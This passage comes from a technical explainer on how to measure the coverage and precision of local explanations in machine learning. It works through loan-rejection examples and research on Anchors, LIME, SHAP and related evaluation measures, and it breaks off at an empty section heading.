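# How many cases a local explanation applies to, and how to measure it

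## What a local explanation is and why it might apply to other cases

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from past examples rather than hand-written instructions. A lender might start with records of several thousand earlier borrowers, each listing a few facts known at the time (credit score, income, size of the loan) and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those records. After that, the numbers stay fixed. The lender enters the same facts, called features, about a new applicant, and the model returns a prediction, such as an 80% risk of default. The lender rejects the applicant because of this prediction.

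The applicant may ask why, and so may the lender's staff. The most accurate models tend to be the hardest to understand, because they can combine hundreds of decision trees or contain millions of numbers. Many explanation methods therefore change the model's inputs and record the effect on its output, without examining how the model works inside. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025), Christoph Molnar divides such methods into global ones, which describe how features affect predictions on average across a dataset, and local ones, which deal with individual predictions. A local explanation is a statement of why the model gave its prediction for one data point, here one applicant.

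Local explanations can be short and still accurate because a complicated model may behave simply in a small area. An earlier edition of the textbook, in *Scope of Interpretability*, uses apartment prices as an example. Price may not rise in a straight line with size across the whole market, but for a 100-square-metre apartment, the predicted price may well follow a straight line when the size changes by ten square metres either way. But a statement that is true of one apartment or applicant can be false of the next. The generality of a local explanation is the extent to which it applies beyond the data point it explains.

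### Three explanations of one rejection

In an invented example, an applicant with a credit score of 630 asks to borrow $15,000. The model estimates the risk of default at 0.80, and the lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.50.

One kind of explanation is a rule, such as "if the credit score is below 650 and the loan is above $10,000, the model predicts a rejection." *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that searches for such rules for any model. An anchor is a set of conditions that the data point meets and that almost always keeps the prediction the same, even when the other features change. For a model of 400 decision trees trained on loans from the Lending Club website, one anchor for predicting a bad loan was a FICO score (the standard American credit score) of 649 or less. An anchor for predicting a good loan was a score between 649 and 699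 with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000.

A local surrogate is a simple model, often linear, that imitates the complicated one near a single data point. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed two years before anchors. LIME generates altered copies of the data point, runs each copy through the model, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. It then looks for the simple model $g$ that makes the weighted error

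$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

small, while using only a few features. Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the applicant, $z$ an altered copy, $D$ a distance, and $\sigma$ a width that sets how quickly the weight falls off. A linear surrogate for the rejected applicant might read: around here, ten more points of credit score lower the risk by 0.03, and another $1,000 of loan raises it by 0.02.

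The remaining form gives each feature a number, its contribution, for how much it raised or lowered this one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take these numbers from Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, and call their version SHAP. The contributions add up to the distance between the model's average prediction and the prediction for this applicant. Suppose that the average is 0.30 and that only two features matter. Reveal the credit score first, and the expected prediction rises to 0.60; reveal the loan amount next, and it reaches 0.80. In the other order the loan amount lifts it from 0.30 to 0.45 and the credit score does the rest. The credit score therefore adds 0.30 in one order and 0.35 in the other, which averages to 0.325, and the loan amount averages 0.175. With $M$ features,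 the average over all orders is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

Only the rule specifies which applicants it applies to. The surrogate applies to cases near the applicant whose decision is being explained, but with no defined boundary, and the contributions are given for that applicant alone.

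### Coverage and precision

We can measure a rule's generality by counting cases. Suppose the lender kept the records of 1,000 applicants out of training. Of these, 120 have a credit score below 650 and want to borrow more than $10,000, so they meet both conditions. The model rejects 114 of the 120, as it rejected the original applicant, and accepts the other six.

Coverage is the share of a stated reference population to which one explanation applies. The population here is the 1,000 held-out applicants, and the coverage is 120/1,000, or 12%. Precision is the share of the points an explanation applies to for which what it says about the model is true: 114/120, or 95%. In symbols, let $A(z)$ be 1 if applicant $z$ meets the conditions and 0 otherwise. For $n$ applicants,

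$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A(z_j), \qquad \mathrm{prec}(A)=\frac{\sum_j A(z_j)\,\mathbf{1}[f(z_j)=f(x)]}{\sum_j A(z_j)},$$

with $f$ now standing for the model's decision to accept or reject. Ribeiro and colleagues define both quantities for anchors in the same way, except that they average over a distribution of altered data points instead of a fixed list of people.

Neither figure means much alone. A rule with no conditions covers all 1,000 applicants, but its precision is only the model's overall rejection rate. A rule that lists every detail of the original applicant's file is certain to be right about that applicant but probably covers nobody else. Precision also measures only how often the rule agrees with the model, and the model may be wrong about borrowers. If all 114 rejected applicants had gone on to repay other loans in full, the rule's precision would still be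 95%.

### What generality is good for

Much of the interest in generality comes from people who want to predict what a model will do next. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as central to interpretability: someone who is often confident about a model's behaviour on new cases, and often mistaken, can hardly claim to understand it. Their example is a model that judges whether a film review is favourable. LIME gave "not" a positive weight when explaining the model's verdict on a review containing "not bad". That was accurate for that sentence, but a reader who applies it to a review containing "not good" will guess wrong, and the explanation includes no warning against this.

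Generality also exposes an explanation to evidence. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a section of an earlier edition of the textbook, Molnar writes that if a second balcony is supposed to raise the price of a house, it should do so for other houses too, or at least for similar ones. In the loan example the six accepted applicants are counterexamples that anybody can look up. The LIME paper has a real case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of a single prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A count then showed that "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those belong to the atheism class. So the oddity in one explanation pointed to a fault in the whole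 dataset. (The 99% is a share of true labels. To get the precision of "Posting means atheism" as an account of the classifier, one would have to count the classifier's own outputs.)

An explanation that covers many cases can also be reused. A lender with a rule that covers 120 people does not need 120 separate explanations, and an auditor who wants an overview of the whole model can read a few broad explanations instead of a thousand narrow ones.

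Molnar's textbook treats generality as one of the properties by which to judge an explanation. The chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* lists it as "representativeness" and asks, "How many instances does an explanation cover?" The weights of a linear regression cover the entire model, while Shapley values represent a single prediction. Molnar gives no formula for representativeness and warns that it is unclear how to measure some of the listed properties correctly. In the earlier edition, however, Molnar proposes a simple measure of generality in *Human-friendly Explanations*. It is called support, and it is the share of all instances that fall under the explanation, the same quantity as coverage. This seems easy to measure for the two-condition rule, but it is harder for a surrogate or a list of contributions because the definition doesn't specify what it means for an explanation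 to apply to an instance.

### Depth and breadth

Philosophers of science also have reasons to prefer general explanations. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) treat an explanation as showing how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. They argue that an explanation is deeper when the generalization it relies on holds under a wider range of changes. For example, a theory of how plants grow would explain more than a formula relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser, because the theory should still hold where the formula fails. They count only changes to the system under study, and say that covering more systems does not make an explanation deeper. Counting the applicants an explanation applies to fits this view if the system is the model, because a second applicant is then another input to the same system.

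*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies the account to explainable AI (XAI). It defines an explanation of a model's output as a generalization that gives the right output, within a chosen margin of error, for the actual input and for at least one other input where the model's output is different. One explanation is better than another if it covers more of these alternative cases and covers them more accurately.

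Buijsman illustrates the two virtues, breadth and accuracy, with examples from Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*. Mary, who carries a certain gene, goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" is a better explanation than "the gene causes bungee-jumping" because it is broader, and also holds for carriers who live nowhere near a bungee site. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is better than "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease" because it is more accurate, since high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. Breadth and accuracy closely resemble coverage and precision. Adding "low-density" is like adding a condition to a rule, which can only shrink the set of matching cases but may remove the exceptions.

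On Buijsman's definition, however, the two-condition rule is not yet a full explanation, because it predicts only rejection and makes no prediction for people outside its conditions. Buijsman raises this objection against LORE, a method that returns a rule together with separate counterfactuals. In one example, the rule denies credit to a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800, while a counterfactual grants it if the income is above 900. Neither shows what happens between 800 and 900. Coverage counts the people who meet a rule's conditions but doesn't measure whether the rule shows where the decision changes, which on the philosophical account is a large part of what makes an explanation deep.

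A more general explanation isn't always better. Buijsman discusses a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. "It saw red" explains a peck better than "it saw scarlet". "It saw something stimulating", meaning red, food or a tickle on the chin, covers the most pecks but is a worse explanation than either. Following Blanchard's *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020), Buijsman proposes leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the case being explained.

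There is some indirect evidence from users that narrow explanations do harm. Buijsman cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a system that advises on insulin doses. Participants who received rules became better at naming the factor behind the advice, but no better at predicting what the system would advise. The experimenters suspected that the rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. The experiment did not compare broad rules with narrow ones, so this remains a hypothesis.

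### When a narrower explanation serves better

Molnar observes in *Human-friendly Explanations* that the rejected applicant wants to know only what would have to change in this particular application, not everything that generally counts for or against a loan. An explanation that meets this need is "You would have been accepted if you had asked for $9,000." It may be true of nobody else, and the rule with 12% coverage does not imply it, because that rule applies only to loans above $10,000.

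People also favour unusual causes, which cover few cases. Molnar borrows an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which students pass a course after giving a presentation, unless the teacher asks questions, in which case an unprepared student will probably fail. If the teacher questions 95 students in 100, the natural explanation of a failure is that the student did not study. If the teacher questions two in 100, Molnar prefers "because the teacher asked", which can apply to no more than 2% of students. Molnar concedes that this contradicts the advice to prefer general explanations, and resolves the conflict by ranking abnormal causes above general ones. A general explanation such as "the house is expensive because it is big" is then good when nothing unusual has happened.

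Support would rank these explanations in the opposite order, so low support does not prove that an explanation did not help the person who received it. However, Buijsman doubts that a tailored explanation can do without generality altogether. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have secured the loan will infer a rule connecting income with the amount one can borrow. On Buijsman's account, this inferred rule is what makes the contrast feel like an explanation. The rule may be wrong, particularly when the model is far from linear, and an applicant who comes back with an even higher income could still be refused.

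## Deciding what counts as a case the explanation applies to

The loan rule covers 12% of the 1,000 held-out applicants. Someone who made different choices before counting could report 38%, 49% or 70% for the same rule without an arithmetic error.

### When an explanation applies

A rule applies to every data point that meets its conditions, whether or not the model's prediction agrees with the rule. The six applicants whom the model accepted therefore lower the loan rule's precision but not its coverage. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also separates precision from coverage. It treats a rule as a box in the space of possible inputs that may contain some points with a different label. If we excluded exceptions like the six applicants, every rule would have a precision of 100%.

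Readers also draw general claims from feature contributions, and Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, apply the same separation to these. Their example is a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. In one sentence the word "memorable" has a SHAP contribution of 0.479, and a reader might conclude that all words more positive than "memorable" contribute at least as much. Zhou and colleagues split such a claim into a function $a$, which picks out the words the claim is about, and a function $b$, which gives the range in which their contributions should lie. With $e(u)$ for the contribution of word $u$,

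$$\text{coverage}=\Pr\big(a(u)=1\big), \qquad \text{validity}=\Pr\big(e(u)\in b(u)\,\big|\,a(u)=1\big).$$

Validity corresponds to precision. The claim about positive words has a coverage of 1.6% and a validity of 3.1%, so in a text of 10,000 words it would apply to about 160 words and hold for about five of them.

Widening the range to [−0.01, 1] raises validity to 90.4% and leaves coverage unchanged. But the claim is now so vague that it would hold for most words picked at random. Zhou and colleagues measure this with sharpness, roughly the probability that a random word's contribution falls outside the range. Sharpness drops from 99.8% to 28.6%. High validity can therefore come from a vague claim, and this can't be detected from coverage.

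A linear surrogate has no conditions for a point to meet and often no stated boundary. If we say it applies wherever its output is close to the model's, its precision is always 100%, because this definition excludes every case where it is wrong. Coverage then measures only the share of cases for which the surrogate is accurate. For example, if the surrogate for the rejected applicant comes within 0.05 of the model's estimated risk for 240 of the 1,000 applicants, its coverage is 24%.

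That number is useful for comparing two surrogates but less useful to somebody with a new applicant's file, who would have to run the model to find out whether the explanation applies. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) rules out such tests by requiring that whether an explanation applies to a point depend only on the point itself, not on its true or predicted label. Ideally, a person should also be able to check whether it applies.

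To measure a surrogate's coverage and precision separately, one has to decide which cases it applies to before looking at its errors. Suppose it applies to applicants whose credit score is within 30 points, and whose loan is within $3,000, of those of the applicant being explained. If 80 people meet both conditions and the surrogate is accurate for 68 of them, its coverage is 8% and its precision is 85%.

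Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated readers of LIME explanations to show how much coverage depends on when a reader takes an explanation to apply. In one test, a small neural network predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. A reader who applied each explanation to every test case had 100% coverage and was right 65.7% of the time. Another reader used an explanation only when the surrogate's probability passed a threshold. The experimenters tuned this threshold until the reader was as precise as one with anchors, at about 93%, and the reader then made predictions for only 1.5% of cases. A real reader could not have found that threshold, because the experimenters used the test answers to set it, and the best value ranged from 67% to 91% across datasets and models.

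Explanations by example also need a rule for which cases they apply to. A counterfactual, in its strict form, is the input closest to the original that gets the opposite decision. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that it therefore implies a region in which every input closer to the original than the counterfactual must keep the original decision. This holds only if the search really found the closest counterfactual. If a method instead justifies a rejection by pointing to a similar past applicant, we can say that the explanation applies to everyone within a fixed distance of that applicant, or to everyone for whom that applicant is the nearest stored example. A reader needs the full list of stored examples to check the second rule.

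### Receiving an explanation and satisfying it

Suppose a model predicts "savannah" for a photograph of a landscape, and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The model also predicts "savannah" for a second photograph, which contains both a zebra and a baobab tree, but this time the method gives the explanation "contains a baobab tree". The second photograph counts as a case of the zebra explanation if we count all the points that satisfy the explanation, but not if we count only the points that received it.

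Dasgupta and colleagues, whose example this is, define a measure for each. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation that the method returns for point $x$. The two sets are

$$C(x)=\{x' : e(x')=e(x)\}, \qquad S(x)=\{x' : e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\},$$

and the measures are the shares of each set that have the same prediction as $x$:

$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid x'\in C(x)\big), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid x'\in S(x)\big).$$

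Here $x'$ is a random draw from the reference population. Averaging over all $x$ gives a score for the whole method. For a rule, sufficiency is the same as precision. When a decision tree supplies the explanations, the two sets are the same, because each point falls in exactly one leaf and its explanation is the conditions on the path to that leaf. The sets can differ for anchors, because several rules can hold for one point while the method returns only one of them.

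Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from Adult, a census dataset of 48,842 records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts that a married 38-year-old man who finished high school and works in farming or fishing earns $50,000 or less. They ran the Anchors method on this record twice, requiring a precision of at least 0.5 the first time and at least 0.95 the second. They then counted how many of the roughly 16,000 test records each explanation applied to.

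| | Loose rule (threshold 0.5) | Strict rule (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | no education beyond high school | the same, plus no capital gain and a census weight of at most 116,736 |
| Records that received the rule | 2,364 | 53 |
| Records that satisfy it | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, records with the same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Consistency | 100% | 100% |
| Sufficiency (precision) | 94.8% | 97.9% |

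The loose rule's conditions hold for about 45% of the test records, and the strict rule's for about 10%. About 14% of the records received the loose rule as their explanation, and about 0.3% received the strict one. The stricter setting reduces the first count by a factor of 4.4 and the second by a factor of 45. The method produces more distinct rules when the threshold is higher, so each rule is given to fewer records, even where its conditions hold for many.

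The perfect consistency is less impressive than it looks. Among the 7,438 people who satisfy the loose rule, the model predicts a high income for 389. None of them received the rule, probably because Anchors takes the model's prediction into account when it picks a rule. As a rule for predicting high income, "no education beyond high school" would be right about 5% of the time, far below even the loose threshold, so Anchors has to find these people a different explanation. Consistency measures how well someone could guess a prediction from the explanation that came with it. But the 389 exceptions matter to a reader who has the rule and a new record, and can check only whether the record meets the rule's conditions.

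A rule's coverage should count the points that satisfy it, and its sufficiency should be reported alongside as its precision. The number of people who receive the rule as their explanation measures something else, such as how many rejected applicants will get a letter giving that reason.

With LIME and SHAP, often only the recipients can be counted, and Dasgupta and colleagues restrict themselves to consistency for both. *DISCRET* (2024), which presents a method for explaining estimates of treatment effects, likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules. SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its contributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two points with identical contributions must have identical predictions. LIME is not. Dasgupta and colleagues give a model that returns 1 when two features have the same sign. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get opposite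 predictions, yet LIME explains both with a weight of 0.44 on the second feature and none on the first. SHAP's perfect score doesn't show that its explanations are general, however. In the Adult test data, about 98% of the unrounded SHAP explanations occurred only once. (Estimating either measure from a limited sample is a separate problem.)

### Choosing the reference population

The quality of an explanation depends on the cases the system will be used for. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser, where an explanation might reasonably ignore marsupials if people use the system in North America, but not if they use it in Australia. An explanation's coverage depends on those cases too.

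Training data is usually the largest collection available. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a fixed dataset, such as a sample of the training data, as a practical proxy for the "true" distribution of inputs. But developers often change the mix of cases before training. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained their models on balanced versions of three datasets. If the data also helped to choose the explanation's cut-offs, the count will tend to make the explanation look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by writing their claims from 300 sentences and scoring them on another 1,910.

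Most readers want to know how many real cases an explanation will fit, and held-out data from the model's actual use comes closest to showing that. But it may have too few points to include any that a narrow explanation fits. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) counts the records covered by rules that guarantee the model's prediction. For a neural network on a dataset of 178 wines, rules from the paper's simpler method covered 1.00 record on average, so each applied only to the wine it explained. For a linear model on a dataset of 748 blood donors, the average was about 520. The wine result shows that the rules are narrow, but the dataset is too small to show how narrow. A rule that fits one wine in a thousand and a rule that fits one in a million would probably both cover only 1 of the 178.

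Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore also count on generated data. For each record they make 100 altered copies, moving every feature by at most $d$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and count the copies that satisfy the rule. They use $d=0.1$ for most datasets and 0.001 for two with 30 or more features. The rules may cover no copies if $d$ is too large and all of them if it is too small. The result is sensitive to this choice. If a rule lets each of its features move by 0.05 in either direction and the copies are spread evenly, then at $d=0.1$ each feature stays within its limits half the time. A rule on two features therefore covers $0.5^2$, or 25%, of the copies, and a rule on 13 features covers $0.5^{13}$, about one copy in 8,000. At $d=0.05$ both rules cover every copy. One can use these figures to rank two rules for the same record, but not to estimate how many real cases either rule fits.

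The anchors paper also defines coverage using a perturbation distribution, and what coverage means depends on the type of data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues build the distribution from a validation dataset, so coverage should stay close to a count of real records. For text, they replace words in the explained sentence with similar words of the same part of speech, so the coverage of "not" and "bad" is a share of the variations on that sentence, not of film reviews in general. For images, they paste part of another picture over the original, and they concede that these perturbations can't be used to compare explanations across images.

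The remaining option is the whole input space, which is every combination of feature values that the model accepts. This suits someone who needs a guarantee or is worried about inputs that nobody has submitted yet, and the result stays the same when the pool of applicants changes. But most of these combinations may never occur, especially where the features constrain one another. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) argues that for most practical purposes the aim is to understand a model on the data it was trained and qualified to operate on. It acknowledges that methods such as LIME have a different aim, which is to understand the model across the entire input space.

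The loan rule shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 held-out applicants defaulted and 700 repaid, and that 99 of those who defaulted and 21 of those who repaid meet the rule's conditions. The lender balanced the training data so that half the records are defaults. In the generated populations, every value in a feature's range is equally likely.

| Reference population | Calculation | Coverage |
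|---|---|---|
| Held-out applicants | (99 + 21) / 1,000 | 12% |
| Balanced training data | ½ × 33% + ½ × 3% | 18% |
| Copies of the applicant, score ±50 and loan ±$5,000 | 70% × 100% | 70% |
| Copies of the applicant, score ±100 and loan ±$10,000 | 60% × 75% | 45% |
| All scores from 300 to 850 and loans from $1,000 to $40,000 | 64% × 77% | 49% |

The rule and the model are the same in every row. Only the held-out figure measures how many of a lender's applicants the rule covers, and it will go out of date if different people start to apply.

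The population can also change which method looks best. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into a group in which about 90% of people earned $50,000 or less and one in which about half did. Of four explanation methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885).

Some authors count only the cases that share the behaviour they want to explain. If the model rejects 300 of the 1,000 applicants, the loan rule covers 114 of those 300, or 38%. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measures coverage this way, over the images on which a classifier shows one particular behaviour. The coverage of individual explanations drops when it is measured over a mixed set of images from several behaviours. The paper takes this as evidence that the explanations are characteristic of their own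 behaviour. That is reasonable, but some of the drop could be mere arithmetic. If an explanation fits 60 of 100 images, adding 300 images that it doesn't fit lowers its coverage from 60% to 15%.

### Other quantities called coverage

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025; final version January 2026) reviews ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects and sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. It uses "coverage" to mean whether a method can produce an explanation for every input, rather than how many cases a given explanation applies to. The difference is easy to miss because the review uses "explanation" for the procedure and "explanans" for what the procedure returns, so the coverage of an explanation is, in its terms, a property of the method.

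According to the *Categorization Scheme* on the review's companion website, run by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), earlier surveys had only vaguely defined "representativeness", the number of cases that one explanation covers, and "broadness", how generally applicable an explanation is. The new definition was meant to be clearer. It measures the share of inputs for which the method gives a valid result, and DFKI lists several meanings of "valid". For a method like LIME, enough of the altered copies must fall on each side of the decision. For a set of rules, at least one rule must capture the input, so the measure is the coverage of the set. For a collection of examples, one example must lie within a chosen distance of the input.

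One of the two quantities can be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. Anchors can always return a valid rule by matching the explained record exactly, so it can reach 100% coverage in the review's sense even if no rule fits a second record. The wine rules come close to this extreme. Every test record got a correct explanation, but the average explanation covered one wine in 178.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, defines coverage in yet another way, as how often humans think they can predict the model's behavior. This measures what readers believe, so it can be high even when an explanation fits few cases. Papers also count different units. The 1.6% in *ExSum* is a share of words, and a word in a short sentence counts more than a word in a long one because Zhou and colleagues draw a sentence first and then a word from it. The term "consistency" is also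 ambiguous, since DFKI uses it for whether a method returns the same explanation when run again on the same input.

### What to state with a coverage figure

A reader can interpret a coverage figure, and somebody else can reproduce it, if the report gives:

- the test for whether the explanation applies to a point, with any distance or error margin it uses;
- whether the count is of points that satisfy the explanation or points that received it;
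- the reference population: its source, date, size and unit, any restriction to one prediction, and for generated data the way of generating it;
- the number of points covered and the precision on those same points, along with how specific the claim is if it gives a range;
- whether the figure belongs to one explanation, an average over many, a set taken together, or the method's ability to return an explanation at all.

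## Counting the cases a rule covers

Once we have chosen a reference population, we can find a rule's coverage by counting the cases it applies to. We can also search for the rule with the largest coverage. This is an explicit aim of the Anchors method (Ribeiro et al., 2018), which considers only rules that agree with the model often enough.

### The trade-off between precision and coverage

Anchors tests rules on altered copies of the data point $x$. Let $D_x$ be the perturbation distribution that produces these copies, and $D_x(\cdot\mid A)$ the same distribution limited to copies that meet the conditions of rule $A$. Then

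$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_x(\cdot\mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_x}\big[A(z)\big].$$

These are the earlier definitions of precision and coverage, with altered copies in place of real applicants. The method tries to solve

$$\max_{A:\;A(x)=1}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

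The user chooses $\tau$, the lowest acceptable precision, and $\delta$, the acceptable risk that the rule's precision is below $\tau$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. The constraint is probabilistic because the method can only estimate a rule's precision from a sample of copies.

The loan data show the threshold's effect. This time we assume that the model rejects 400 of the 1,000 held-out applicants and that we know each rule's precision on these people exactly. We start with no conditions and add three, all true of the rejected applicant.

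| Conditions | Applicants who match | Of these, rejected | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 | 100% | 40% |
| Credit score below 650 | 400 | 320 | 40% | 80% |
| The same, and loan above $10,000 | 120 | 114 | 12% | 95% |
| The same, and income below $30,000 | 40 | 40 | 4% | 100% |

A threshold of 75% selects the credit-score rule. The two longer rules also meet this threshold, but they cover fewer people. A threshold of 90% selects the rule with two conditions, and a threshold of 99% selects the rule with three.

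The loan condition removes 74 of the credit-score rule's 80 exceptions, but also 206 rejected applicants whom that rule described correctly. The income condition removes the last six exceptions and another 74 correct cases, or about 12 correct cases per exception, compared with about 3 for the loan condition. Adding a condition usually raises precision, but can lower it if the condition excludes a larger share of the rejections than of the acceptances.

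In practice, Anchors measures precision on partly artificial records. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features named in the rule and fill in the rest of each copy from a row of the validation data. A copy can therefore combine our applicant's credit score of 630 with the income and employment history of somebody who scored 800. If people with low scores tend to earn less, the real applicants who meet the rule will be poorer on average than the copies. The model may classify them differently, so the 95% guarantee applies only to the copies.

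### How the search works

Twenty possible conditions can be combined into more than a million rules, too many to test one by one. Anchors instead starts from the empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time, each taken from the data point it is explaining.

Suppose the user asks for 90% precision and the applicant's file has four conditions: low credit score, large loan, low income, and less than two years in the present job. In the first round, the method compares the four rules with one condition each. It keeps several of the most precise and adds a condition to each in the next round, a technique called beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten. A simpler version keeps only the best rule and stops as soon as that rule is precise enough. It therefore can't undo an unlucky choice, and it finds a short rule without checking whether a longer one covers more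 cases.

In the second round, the rule on credit score and loan size is precise enough and covers 12% of people, so it becomes the best valid rule. The search continues but discards any candidate that covers less than 12%, because adding conditions can't increase coverage. The rule on score, loan and income covers only 4%, so the method drops it without using queries to estimate its precision. Suppose the rule on score and income covers 18% with 88% precision, and adding the job condition lowers coverage to 14% and raises precision to 92%. This three-condition rule covers more people than the current best rule, which has two, so it becomes the new best rule. The search ends when no candidates remain.

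Most of the cost lies in estimating precision, since every copy requires a query to the model. A fixed number of copies per rule would waste queries on hopeless candidates and leave close contests undecided. Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013, to decide where the next queries should go. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each rule's precision. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ copies has kept the original prediction, the limits are the smallest and largest $q$ for which

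$$n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta,$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the limits more cautious. With $\beta=3$ and 100 copies, a rule that was right 50 times has limits of 38% and 62%, and a rule that was right 95 times has limits of 88% and 99%.

To pick a single best rule, the algorithm takes the rule with the highest estimated precision so far and, from the others, the rule with the highest upper limit. It tests one more copy for each, updates the limits and repeats. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the first rule's lower limit, and chooses the first rule. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the chosen rule's precision is within ten percentage points of the most precise candidate's with a probability of at least 95%. A version of this procedure selects the ten best rules.

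A rule must pass a separate test before it counts as an anchor. If $\tau$ lies between the rule's limits, the method keeps sampling until both limits are on the same side of $\tau$. A rule whose true precision is exactly 95%, like the two-condition loan rule, could keep a search with a 95% threshold sampling indefinitely, which is one reason to cap the number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The procedure controls the risk of accepting an imprecise rule, but it does not guarantee the largest possible coverage, because the best rule may be an extension of a candidate that the beam search dropped.

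Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, includes a version of Anchors that estimates coverage from 10,000 samples by default. According to Alibi's documentation, it also stores the precision and coverage of the partial rules leading up to the final one. A user can therefore see how much precision each condition added and how much coverage it removed, as in the loan table, rather than only the rule that met the threshold.

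### The 2018 experiment with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: Adult, records of people released from prison, and Lending Club loans. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They explained every case in a validation set and simulated users who applied each explanation to a separate test set. Coverage was the share of test cases for which a user made a prediction, and precision was the share of those predictions that matched the model's.

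A user with an anchor makes a prediction only when the conditions hold. The two LIME users are the ones described earlier: one applies every explanation to every case, and the other follows a threshold tuned on the test answers to match the precision of anchors. (A cut-off based on distance from the explained case gave strictly worse results.)

| Dataset and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME on every case | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
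|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Prison releases, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Prison releases, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Prison releases, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
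| Lending Club, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending Club, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending Club, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

When applied to every case, LIME was wrong about roughly one in five at best and one in three at worst. With the tuned threshold, it covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine comparisons and fewer in four, including all three on the loan data, so neither method was clearly better on coverage. The advantage of anchors in this experiment is that users reach high precision without help from the test answers. The simulation assumes that users never misapply a rule, and the paper examines that assumption in a separate study with 26 people.

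The table also shows that coverage was highest for logistic regression and lowest for the neural network on every dataset, with both anchors and tuned LIME. Coverage therefore depends on the model as well as the method, and a low figure may mean only that the model has few simple regions to describe. In two of the rows for prison releases, the anchors' average precision fell below the 95% that the search required. A likely cause is that the search measured precision on generated copies, while the experiment measured it on real records.

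### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

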